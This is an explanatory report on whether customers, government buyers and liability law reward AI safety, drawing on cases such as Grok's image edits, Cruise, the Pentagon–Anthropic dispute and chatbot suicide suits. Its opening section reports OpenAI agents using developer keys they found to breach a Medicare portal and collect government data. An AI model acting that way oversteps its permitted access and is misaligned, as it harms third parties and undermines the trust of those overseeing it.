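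Governments reacted angrily, but their response has done OpenAI little harm so far. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a forensic investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). He later called the incident completely unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor. In the United States, agents had also used developer keys they found to collect data from the Department of Education, though all the data was public. President Trump nevertheless ruled out "putting on brakes".

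The largest known costs are ones that OpenAI imposed on itself. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in September the company paused training for the second time in three months. A pause can be expensive in a race with other developers, but OpenAI has not said how much this one cost. Searching its records for further incidents costs OpenAI $500,000 a day, according to *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026). At that rate, three months would cost about $45 million, or less than four cents for each of OpenAI's weekly users.

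OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users on 29 September, five days after news of the Medicare breach, which was too soon for the figure to reflect any reaction. The total does suggest that few users left after the Hugging Face attack in July, though growth may have slowed. Market share doesn't show the effect of these incidents either, because it was already falling before they became public. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the decline in June, when Google's Gemini was catching up for other reasons.

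No business or government is known to have cancelled a contract with OpenAI over the incidents or to have demanded new terms, but such negotiations are usually private. In November OpenAI gave four outside assessors access to its work. The timing suggests the incidents played a part, but nothing shows that customers asked for outside access.

Most users had little reason to leave, because the Medicare breach harmed a third party and the assistant they used every day worked as well as before. They learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records. Without that search, the chance that customers trace a failure to the firm, which is d in the firm's condition for taking a precaution, would have been close to zero.

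### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to show them in underwear or transparent clothing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The customers who requested the images got what they wanted, though the people pictured had not asked for them.

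Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January, and Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers and then stopped Grok from undressing real people in images. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about a month.

Customers and investors showed no sign of leaving. Grok's share of the chatbot app market reached a record 15.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to figures from the data company Apptopia that Fortune (2026) published in early February. The record share makes a large exodus unlikely, but the yearly comparison can't show whether growth slowed in January. Some people may have installed the app because of the scandal.

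xAI announced $20 billion of new funding on 6 January, while the images were still spreading. Investors had probably agreed to most of it beforehand. In February, however, when the scandal was well known, Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over xAI at a valuation of $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so that price is weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. The US Defense Department also announced during the scandal that it would add Grok to its networks.

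### Cruise and Waymo

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side-on collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It judged the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff, who knew about the dragging, had not mentioned it.

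Cruise then stopped its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its employees in December. It paid comparatively small fines of $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report.

Cruise began to recover. It resumed supervised testing in 2024, and in August Uber agreed to offer Cruise's cars to passengers. But in December General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion in it. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition. It had already lost about $1.9 billion on Cruise in the first nine months of 2023, mostly before the collision, so it might have given up eventually anyway. Still, the suspension kept Cruise off the road for a year while its main rival was growing.

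That rival was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by early 2026. Passengers evidently did not hold Cruise's collision against all robotaxis for long, though some may have avoided them at first.

Waymo also publishes its crash record. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's own researchers made this comparison, but outsiders can check much of it because companies must report robotaxi crashes to the federal government. Cruise had driven only about five million miles without a driver. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so Cruise's record was far too short to show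 how its cars compared on fatal accidents, and California had to judge the company by one terrible crash and how openly Cruise described it.

Waymo has had failures too. In December 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. The following month one of its cars hit a child near a school in California, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the crash, and the federal regulator opened an investigation but left the cars on the road. About ten days later investors put $16 billion into the company at a valuation of $126 billion. Waymo's better record, its openness and the milder injury could each explain why its outcome differed from Cruise's, but we can't tell which of these mattered by comparing only two companies.

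### Why share prices say little so far

The four AI failures are poorly suited to event studies like those of drug and car recalls. Character.AI never had publicly traded shares, and neither did xAI when the images spread. GM's shares were publicly traded, but on the day California suspended Cruise, GM also published its quarterly results and a strike spread to one of its largest factories. Nobody can tell from that day's share price what investors thought of the suspension.

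Alphabet's shares reacted more clearly to a different kind of failure. In February 2023, an advertisement for Bard, its first chatbot, included a wrong answer about a space telescope. The shares fell by 7.7% on the day the error became widely known, cutting the company's market value by some $100 billion, while the Nasdaq index fell by 1.7%. If Alphabet normally moved in line with the index, its abnormal return was about −6%. But Microsoft had presented an AI search engine the day before, so investors may have worried more about Alphabet losing the race in AI than about one mistake. The error also endangered nobody. This single case is therefore better evidence of what a company loses by seeming less capable than of what it loses by being unsafe.

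### Which failures bring a penalty?

The number of people harmed is a poor guide to how much a company loses. Cruise never carried the public again after one of its cars injured a woman, while Grok produced millions of images and its owner kept raising money. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since each became famous for its own reasons, but some features do fit the pattern of losses.

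How much a company loses depends most clearly on whether somebody can stop its product. Suppose a company earns a profit of $10 million a month. If a scandal drives away 5% of its customers for six months, it loses about $3 million. If a regulator suspends its permit for the same six months, it loses $60 million, even if every customer would have stayed. Robotaxis need a permit to operate, but chatbots generally do not. Indonesia and Malaysia could block Grok, but only in their own countries.

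A company's finances matter almost as much. Character.AI and Cruise both relied on backers to cover large losses, and a scandal gave those backers a reason to stop. OpenAI and xAI also spent heavily, but they had enough support to wait until attention moved on. The penalty for a safety failure therefore depends on much more than how careless the company was, since the same failure can ruin a financially weak company and do little harm to a strong one.

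Concealment appears to make regulators harsher. It was part of California's case against Cruise, and OpenAI's late email seems to have angered the Australian government more than the stolen files did. But OpenAI has faced few consequences for the delay so far, and a company that never finds or reports a breach may face none.

Customers seem to react when they fear they could be the next victims. Anyone who bought Tylenol in 1982 might have swallowed a poisoned capsule. Most of Character.AI's adult users did not identify with a vulnerable teenager, and people who wrote emails with ChatGPT had nothing to fear from a break-in at an Australian website. If an assistant leaked thousands of its own customers' files, the failure would be much more like the Tylenol case, but none of these four companies has faced a failure of that kind.

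## What safety do business and government buyers of AI demand?

An organisation that buys an AI assistant for hundreds of employees can ask for evidence of safety before any data leaks, and it can refuse to sign a contract without that evidence. Official guidance on such purchases mostly sets minimum conditions, which a developer must meet to make the sale but gains nothing by exceeding. Some buyers also see safeguards as faults. In 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models.

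### How an organisation buys an AI assistant

Suppose the accounting firm wants an assistant for 400 employees. It first lists its requirements, for example that client files stay private and that a manager can stop the assistant at any time. It then sends developers a security questionnaire on topics such as encryption, staff access to data and past breaches. Reassuring answers are easy to write, so the firm also asks for evidence, such as an independent auditor's report, a certificate or a trial on its own files. It scores the bids and negotiates a contract with the winner. After that, it monitors the assistant through activity logs, incident reports and repeated tests.

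Writing the requirements makes someone at the firm consider safety that employees take for granted, and the evidence helps the firm judge safety that employees cannot observe. The process does little for outsiders unless the firm or a law adds a requirement to protect them. Monitoring matters more for an AI assistant than for a chainsaw, because the developer may replace the model within months with one that the firm's original tests did not cover.

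### A pass mark or a score

A buyer can set a safety standard that every bid must meet, or it can give safer bids more marks. Suppose the accounting firm receives two bids that differ only in price and in how often the assistant leaks a file. Employees will give the assistant 200,000 tasks a year, and each leak costs the firm $1,000.

Under a pass mark, the firm rejects any assistant that leaks more than once in 10,000 tasks and buys the cheapest of the rest. Under a scoring rule, the lowest bid gets 80 points for price, and higher bids get proportionally fewer. Each bid also gets 10 points for every tenfold reduction in leaks below the required level, up to 20 points.

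| | Bid A | Bid B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per year | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Leak rate | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 100,000 tasks |
| Expected leaks per year | 20 | 2 |
| Result with a pass mark | Passes and wins | Passes and loses |
| Points for price | 80 | 72.7 |
| Points for safety | 0 | 10 |
| Total points | 80 | 82.7 |
| Result with scoring | Loses | Wins |

With the pass mark, the firm saves $10,000 on the price but can expect to lose $18,000 more to leaks. The pass mark is a safety floor, and Bid B's developer earns nothing for being ten times safer than it requires. With scoring, that developer could charge up to about $114,000 and still win. The extra $14,000 is the market reward for its safer product, which is v in the firm's condition for taking a precaution.

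The reward for safety depends on the weights. If the firm gave price 90 points and each tenfold improvement 5, Bid B would lose by 86.8 points to 90. A buyer can therefore say that it scores safety and still choose the less safe product nearly every time.

However, pass marks are easier to check than extra points for greater safety. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant leaks less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 test tasks without a leak. Showing that it leaks less than once in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000. If the firm accepts developers' own figures instead of testing, a careless developer can claim the extra points too.

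A public buyer can also score bids on their benefits to people who are not its customers. Since 2021, British central government departments have had to give at least 10% of the marks in larger tenders to "social value", which covers aims such as local jobs and lower emissions. A department could in principle score AI bids the same way on the risk their systems pose to strangers.

### What government documents ask for

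The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires federal agencies to obtain trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost. Their contracts must also prohibit vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent.

A companion memorandum, M-25-21, covers "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's benefits. According to the National Law Review, agencies must ensure human oversight, offer the people affected a remedy or an appeal, and stop or pause any use that does not meet the minimum practices. Officials can waive these practices but must publish their reasons. The rules protect members of the public, who did not choose the system, from harm that an ordinary buyer might ignore.

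In December 2025, OMB added memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and sets out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking overlaps with safety, since an assistant that invents a tax rule can harm its user, while neutrality has more to do with politics. Both memoranda were still part of federal buying policy in May 2026, when the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) explained them to the department's purchasing staff.

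Vendors can satisfy M-26-04 largely with their own paperwork. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* lists the minimum as an acceptable-use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, guidance for users and a way for them to send feedback. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) adds that agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An agency that buys through a reseller may learn even less, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation.

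The European Union's closest equivalent is a set of contract clauses that public buyers can copy. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document without official status, and its use is voluntary. This full version follows the EU's AI Act, which classifies uses such as selecting job applicants as high-risk. A lighter version, *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI (MCC-AI-Light)* (2026), is meant for other AI purchases.

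| Document | Safety properties | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Human oversight, appeals, protection of government data | Tests before use, a risk assessment and contract terms |
| M-26-04 | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | The vendor's policies, model cards and user guidance |
| EU clauses, full version | Risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy, security | Technical documents, activity logs and audits |
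| EU clauses, light version | Risk management, data governance, transparency | Documents agreed with the supplier |

None of these documents provides extra marks for a vendor that exceeds the requirements, though a buyer can add its own scored criterion. Like the ISO certificate, they also focus more on how a developer should work than on how often its product is allowed to fail.

Public contracts may influence private ones. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the European clauses as an increasingly trusted source of good practice for companies. If many buyers copied them, a developer could prepare one set of evidence for all its customers, and smaller buyers would get terms they could not have negotiated alone.

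### What vendors promise in their contracts

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise not to train their general models on business customers' data by default, and they offer independent audit reports on their security. An individual subscriber may have to change a setting to get the same data protection, so developers evidently think businesses care more about it or would refuse to buy without it. But once every large developer makes the promise, this protection looks like a must-be attribute.

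AI developers have done more to protect customers from copyright claims than from any other risk. An author might sue a customer who publishes AI-generated text or code that resembles the author's work. Microsoft announced in September 2023 that it would defend business customers against such claims and pay any resulting damages. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises within a few months. These promises, called indemnities, have conditions. For example, Microsoft's customers must leave its content filters on and must not try to produce infringing material.

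An indemnity works like a warranty. If one customer in 1,000 faces a copyright claim costing $500,000, promising to pay those claims costs the developer an average of $500 per customer. A filter that halves the risk saves $250 per customer, so the developer gains by spending up to that much on it, even if no customer knows it exists. A careless rival whose models copy four times as often would need to set aside $2,000 per customer to make the same promise. Customers can therefore learn something about a hidden risk by comparing this contract term before buying.

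This signal has weakened now that all the large developers send it. A rich company can also afford to promise to cover claims without being careful, and customers cannot see how much it pays out. Still, the developer has a reason to reduce copying, because it pays the claims.

The injured author is a third party but can sue the buyer, so the buyer asks the developer for an indemnity. No customer asks for one on behalf of a fraudster's victims.

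Customers have weaker protection against leaks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms have limited most liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If the accounting firm pays $110,000 a year and loses $2 million in a leak, it could recover at most 5.5% of its loss, and only if it could show that the developer was responsible. Large customers can negotiate a higher limit, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms or buy elsewhere. The indemnity lets customers see that they have legal protection, but because liability for leaks is limited, they have to take privacy more on trust.

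### What companies say they look for

Independent evidence on how companies choose AI models is scarce, and investors in AI developers published two of the best-known surveys. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers and reported that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability. Several models may have become accurate enough for the work, leaving buyers to compare them on other qualities. "Security" here mostly means protecting the company's own data, so the survey provides little evidence about demand for other kinds of safety.

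Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders the same year. Only 11% had switched AI vendors in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor. Menlo concluded that performance drove their choices more than price. The firm profits if people believe that Anthropic's customers are loyal, and both surveys are old for such a fast-moving market. If the low switching rate is roughly right, though, only a serious safety failure would make a business leave, and a safer newcomer would find it hard to win business from an established developer.

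Microsoft seems to expect buyers to want control over their AI. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A month later, according to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control. He argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

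The ability to stop an assistant is easier to sell than a low leak rate, because a buyer can watch a manager do it in a demonstration. Stopping is therefore partly a search quality. It is much harder to check whether the assistant would also stop in an unusual situation when it had a strong reason to continue. Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code is therefore evidence of what a large vendor thinks its customers want to hear, but not of what they will pay for.

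### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also wanted control over its AI, and disagreed with Anthropic about who should decide what the AI was used for. The undisputed facts are in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic had passed the department's safety and security checks. It received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI rather than a person controls the use of deadly force. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or enforce the limits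 technically.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. A military buyer has its own reasons to avoid an unreliable weapon, although the weapon's mistakes would also harm bystanders. The limit on surveillance mainly protects people whom the customer might want to watch, so Anthropic could hardly expect that customer to pay for it.

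According to the same court's summary in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department held that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. A government answers to voters and courts in a way that a supplier does not, and a commander needs to know what a tool will do. The government's lawyer later told an appeals court that new limits were a real prospect, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

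On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the concerns were understandable but that many other vendors had never raised them. A buyer with such alternatives can penalise a vendor for a safeguard by taking its money elsewhere. Hegseth went beyond that, giving Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms and threatening, if it refused, to declare it a "supply chain risk" or force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused two days later.

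On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He made the formal designation on 3 March. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies cut off access within days.

The penalty put far more revenue at risk than the original contract was worth. Over 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the measures would mean for them. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the US drug regulator. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of the $200 million agreement. This is the company's own forecast, and a court order soon suspended the measures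 in that case. The episode still shows how one buyer can make a safeguard expensive by influencing customers who don't object to it.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an adversary that might sabotage a system.

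The government's conduct weakened its case. A day after the formal designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Lin thought officials would hardly have done either if they had really feared sabotage. The government's interest in Mythos also suggests that a capable model can still attract a buyer that dislikes its maker's limits.

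The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the department on 25 September. The court applied a broader 2018 law covering manipulation of a product by "any person". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic cannot switch off a model the department already has, but it shapes each new version through training. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

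The majority thought that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the law. She thought the law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

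The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned similar rulings before.

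Neither court questioned the department's right to buy from someone else. They disagreed over whether it could also label the seller a danger, which currently depends on the law the department uses. A developer deciding whether to keep an unpopular safeguard can plan for the ordinary loss of a sale much more easily than for a designation that frightens other customers. Even a developer that expects to win in court may drop the safeguard to avoid months of uncertainty.

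### How the public reacted

Consumers responded very differently from the Defense Department. OpenAI took Anthropic's place in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million, and some people called for a boycott (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). On 28 February, the day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often that day as the day before, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War*. Over the next few days, removals averaged about three times their usual rate.

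These percentages may make the movement look larger than it was. If one ChatGPT user in 1,000 normally removed the app each day, tripling that rate would still leave 997 who kept it. Digiday published estimates from another data company, Similarweb, which showed Claude's downloads rising 69% in a day to about 186,000 on 1 March. ChatGPT still had more, at about 312,000, and had grown slightly.

Claude was also gaining before the ban. It had climbed from outside the top 100 to sixth place by 25 February, two days before Trump's order (El-Taher, 2026). The public argument over military use had begun by then and may have caused some of that rise, but the ban cannot explain all of Claude's gains. Anthropic reported that its number of free users had grown by 60% and its paid subscriptions had doubled. The subscriptions are better evidence of a market reward than downloads, because people had to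 pay for them.

It is unclear what these customers were rewarding. Some may have wanted limits on AI weapons, while others may have disliked the President or heard of Claude for the first time. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement contained similar limits, although Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. Few customers could have judged which contract protected people better, but one company's public refusal of a powerful buyer was easy to see, far more so than an ordinary safeguard.

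The surge did not turn Claude into most people's main assistant. ChatGPT was still far ahead in Zou's survey that June.

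## Do liability and insurance supply the incentive that customers do not?

Courts can make a developer pay for harm that does not drive customers away, but only if somebody sues and can show what caused the harm. Liability therefore gives developers more reason to prevent severe injuries that leave a record, such as the deaths that led to the current chatbot lawsuits, than to prevent unnoticed leaks or small losses spread over many people. Insurance can strengthen the incentive, but a developer has little reason to insure against claims it does not expect to pay.

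### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

Imagine an AI health assistant that sometimes tells users to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Sixty users a year end up in hospital, at a cost of $100,000 each. The developer could add a check that compares every suggested dose with published limits. The check would cost $2 million a year and prevent 50 of the 60 injuries, or $5 million of harm.

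Under negligence, the developer pays only for injuries it could have prevented by taking reasonable care. A court that weighs costs against benefits would find a developer negligent for leaving out this check. Under strict liability in its purest form, the developer pays for every injury the assistant causes, however careful the developer was.

| Rule | Damages without the check | Damages with the check | Saving from the check |
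|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Pure strict liability | $6 million | $1 million | $5 million |

If every victim sues and wins, the developer adds the check under either negligence or strict liability. Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) that negligence works well only if the court sets the required level of care correctly, whereas under strict liability the firm itself weighs the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent. But users who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful, so economists usually recommend combining strict liability with a rule that accounts for the victim's own carelessness.

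American product liability lies between the two. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the label "strict" misleading, because the product must also be defective. A product is defective if it differs from its intended design, is badly designed or lacks a necessary warning. Since a developer generally gives the same model to many users, claims about chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. The injured user can try to prove a design defect by pointing to a safer alternative, such as the dose check.

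California also lets some victims argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, though not if the jury needs expert testimony to judge the design. Customers who take a safe dose for granted pay nothing extra for it, but this test lets a court hold the developer to their expectation.

### Is product liability worth its cost?

Polinsky and Shavell doubt that product liability is worth its cost for many widely sold products. They accept that liability makes firms more careful, raises the price of risky products so that people buy fewer of them, and compensates victims. But they count only the benefits it adds to those that other institutions provide. A carmaker already fears losing sales and has to meet safety standards, and health insurance often pays an injured driver's medical bills.

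Polinsky and Shavell weigh these benefits against the legal costs, which exceed a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. If chatbot lawsuits paid victims $100 million a year, lawyers and courts would cost at least another $100 million. If insurers would have paid the victims anyway, the suits would have to prevent about $100 million of harm a year to be worthwhile. They also cite studies of private aircraft, motor vehicles and childhood vaccines that found no measurable effect of liability on safety.

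They make an exception for harm to strangers, which the market does not already penalise.

Goldberg and Zipursky reply that this is far too little evidence for abandoning a body of law. They dismiss the cases of falling sales as anecdotes and think that Polinsky and Shavell trust markets, regulators and health insurers too much. They argue that if liability and regulation overlap, one could just as well dismantle the regulation. They also defend liability as a matter of justice, because they think a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account, whatever the effect on accident rates.

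In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, a rejoinder to their critics, Polinsky and Shavell deny that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They say the case for liability depends on the product. They point out that their critics cite no study in which liability reduced product accidents and do not discuss its costs, which they compare to a $100 fee for every $100 withdrawn from a cash machine. In response to the argument that liability serves justice, they ask how far a firm is held to account when its insurer pays.

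Much of this dispute is about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is poor. Viscusi reviews the evidence and calls it mixed. Moderate liability costs were associated with more spending on research and new products, and very high costs with less. According to a comparison of American states, several limits on liability prevented 24,000 accidental deaths over two decades. Neither finding settles much for AI, because new products are only a rough proxy for safe ones and states that limit liability may differ in other ways. Viscusi also observes that courts seem especially hard on unfamiliar risks. This is more relevant to AI, because a developer that can't predict the damages it might owe can't easily tell which precautions are worth taking.

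### Does the argument fit AI?

Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to add little for widely sold products, but only where market forces and regulation are strong. ChatGPT is very widely sold, but both forces are weaker for chatbots than for cars, where they may make liability redundant. OpenAI and xAI appear to have lost few customers after their failures in 2026, and an American chatbot needs no permit to operate.

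Liability is limited because customers can't sue over a failure they can't trace. It adds the most incentive when the victim knows what happened but other customers feel unaffected. One example is a teenager's death after months of recorded conversations with a chatbot, where the family may have the chat logs while most users carry on as before.

Some evidence suggests that such suits change behaviour. After a California family sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company announced parental controls and alerts for parents when a teenager may be in distress, according to ThePrint. Publicity and pressure from regulators may have contributed, so the timing doesn't prove that the prospect of damages was the reason.

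Lawsuits can also reveal hidden failures, because courts can order a company to hand over internal records. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that this matters much for widely sold products, whose problems tend to become public anyway. But AI may be an exception, since the public learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own logs.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software, including AI systems. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier ones. Each member state must put the new rules into national law.

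An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. A developer remains responsible for defects that its updates introduce, and it cannot use its terms of service to exclude or limit this liability.

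The rules on evidence matter most for AI. A user injured by the health assistant's advice would first need to present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refused, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. The court would also presume a defect if the assistant failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

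A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The user then has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes that it exists. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Easier proof can lead a developer to take precautions before anyone is hurt. In the health assistant example, the dose check costs $2 million. If victims recover a fifth of their losses, the check saves the developer only $1 million in damages, so the developer leaves it out. If the new rules raised that share to half, the check would save $2.5 million and be worth including. In the firm's condition for taking a precaution, this change is a larger s in the liability term.

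The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Users and injured bystanders can claim, but companies cannot. The directive also excludes data used for work and purely financial losses. After a leak, the accounting firm therefore has to rely on its contract or on national law.

A second proposal, the AI liability directive, would have helped claimants recover some of those losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against companies that use AI. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) attributes some of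 the remaining ambiguity in European law to that withdrawal.

### What American courts have decided

The first major ruling on chatbot deaths came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit by the Florida mother whose son had used Character.AI. The company argued that software is not a tangible good and is therefore not covered by strict product liability. The court rejected that argument on 21 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Judge Anne Conway let the design claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

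Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of cases against social media companies, in which courts had considered how a platform's design works rather than whether the platform is a physical object. The claims against Google also went forward, which matters for companies whose technology others build on.

At this stage of a case, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the decision (*The Warning Label*, scenarica). Other courts can therefore follow Conway's reasoning or ignore it.

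*Raine v. OpenAI*, the California suit, concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* alleges design defects and missing warnings, each under both strict liability and negligence. The family argues that a safer design already existed. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, OpenAI had a working safeguard for a risk that often led to lawsuits but had not applied it to one that, until then, rarely did.

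OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the boy had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

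In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped Raine's case with eleven others to be handled together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove OpenAI had been careless.

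Another open question is whether Section 230 protects AI companies. This 1996 law shields websites from liability for what other people post on them. A chatbot learns from other people's text but writes its own answers, so the protection may not apply.

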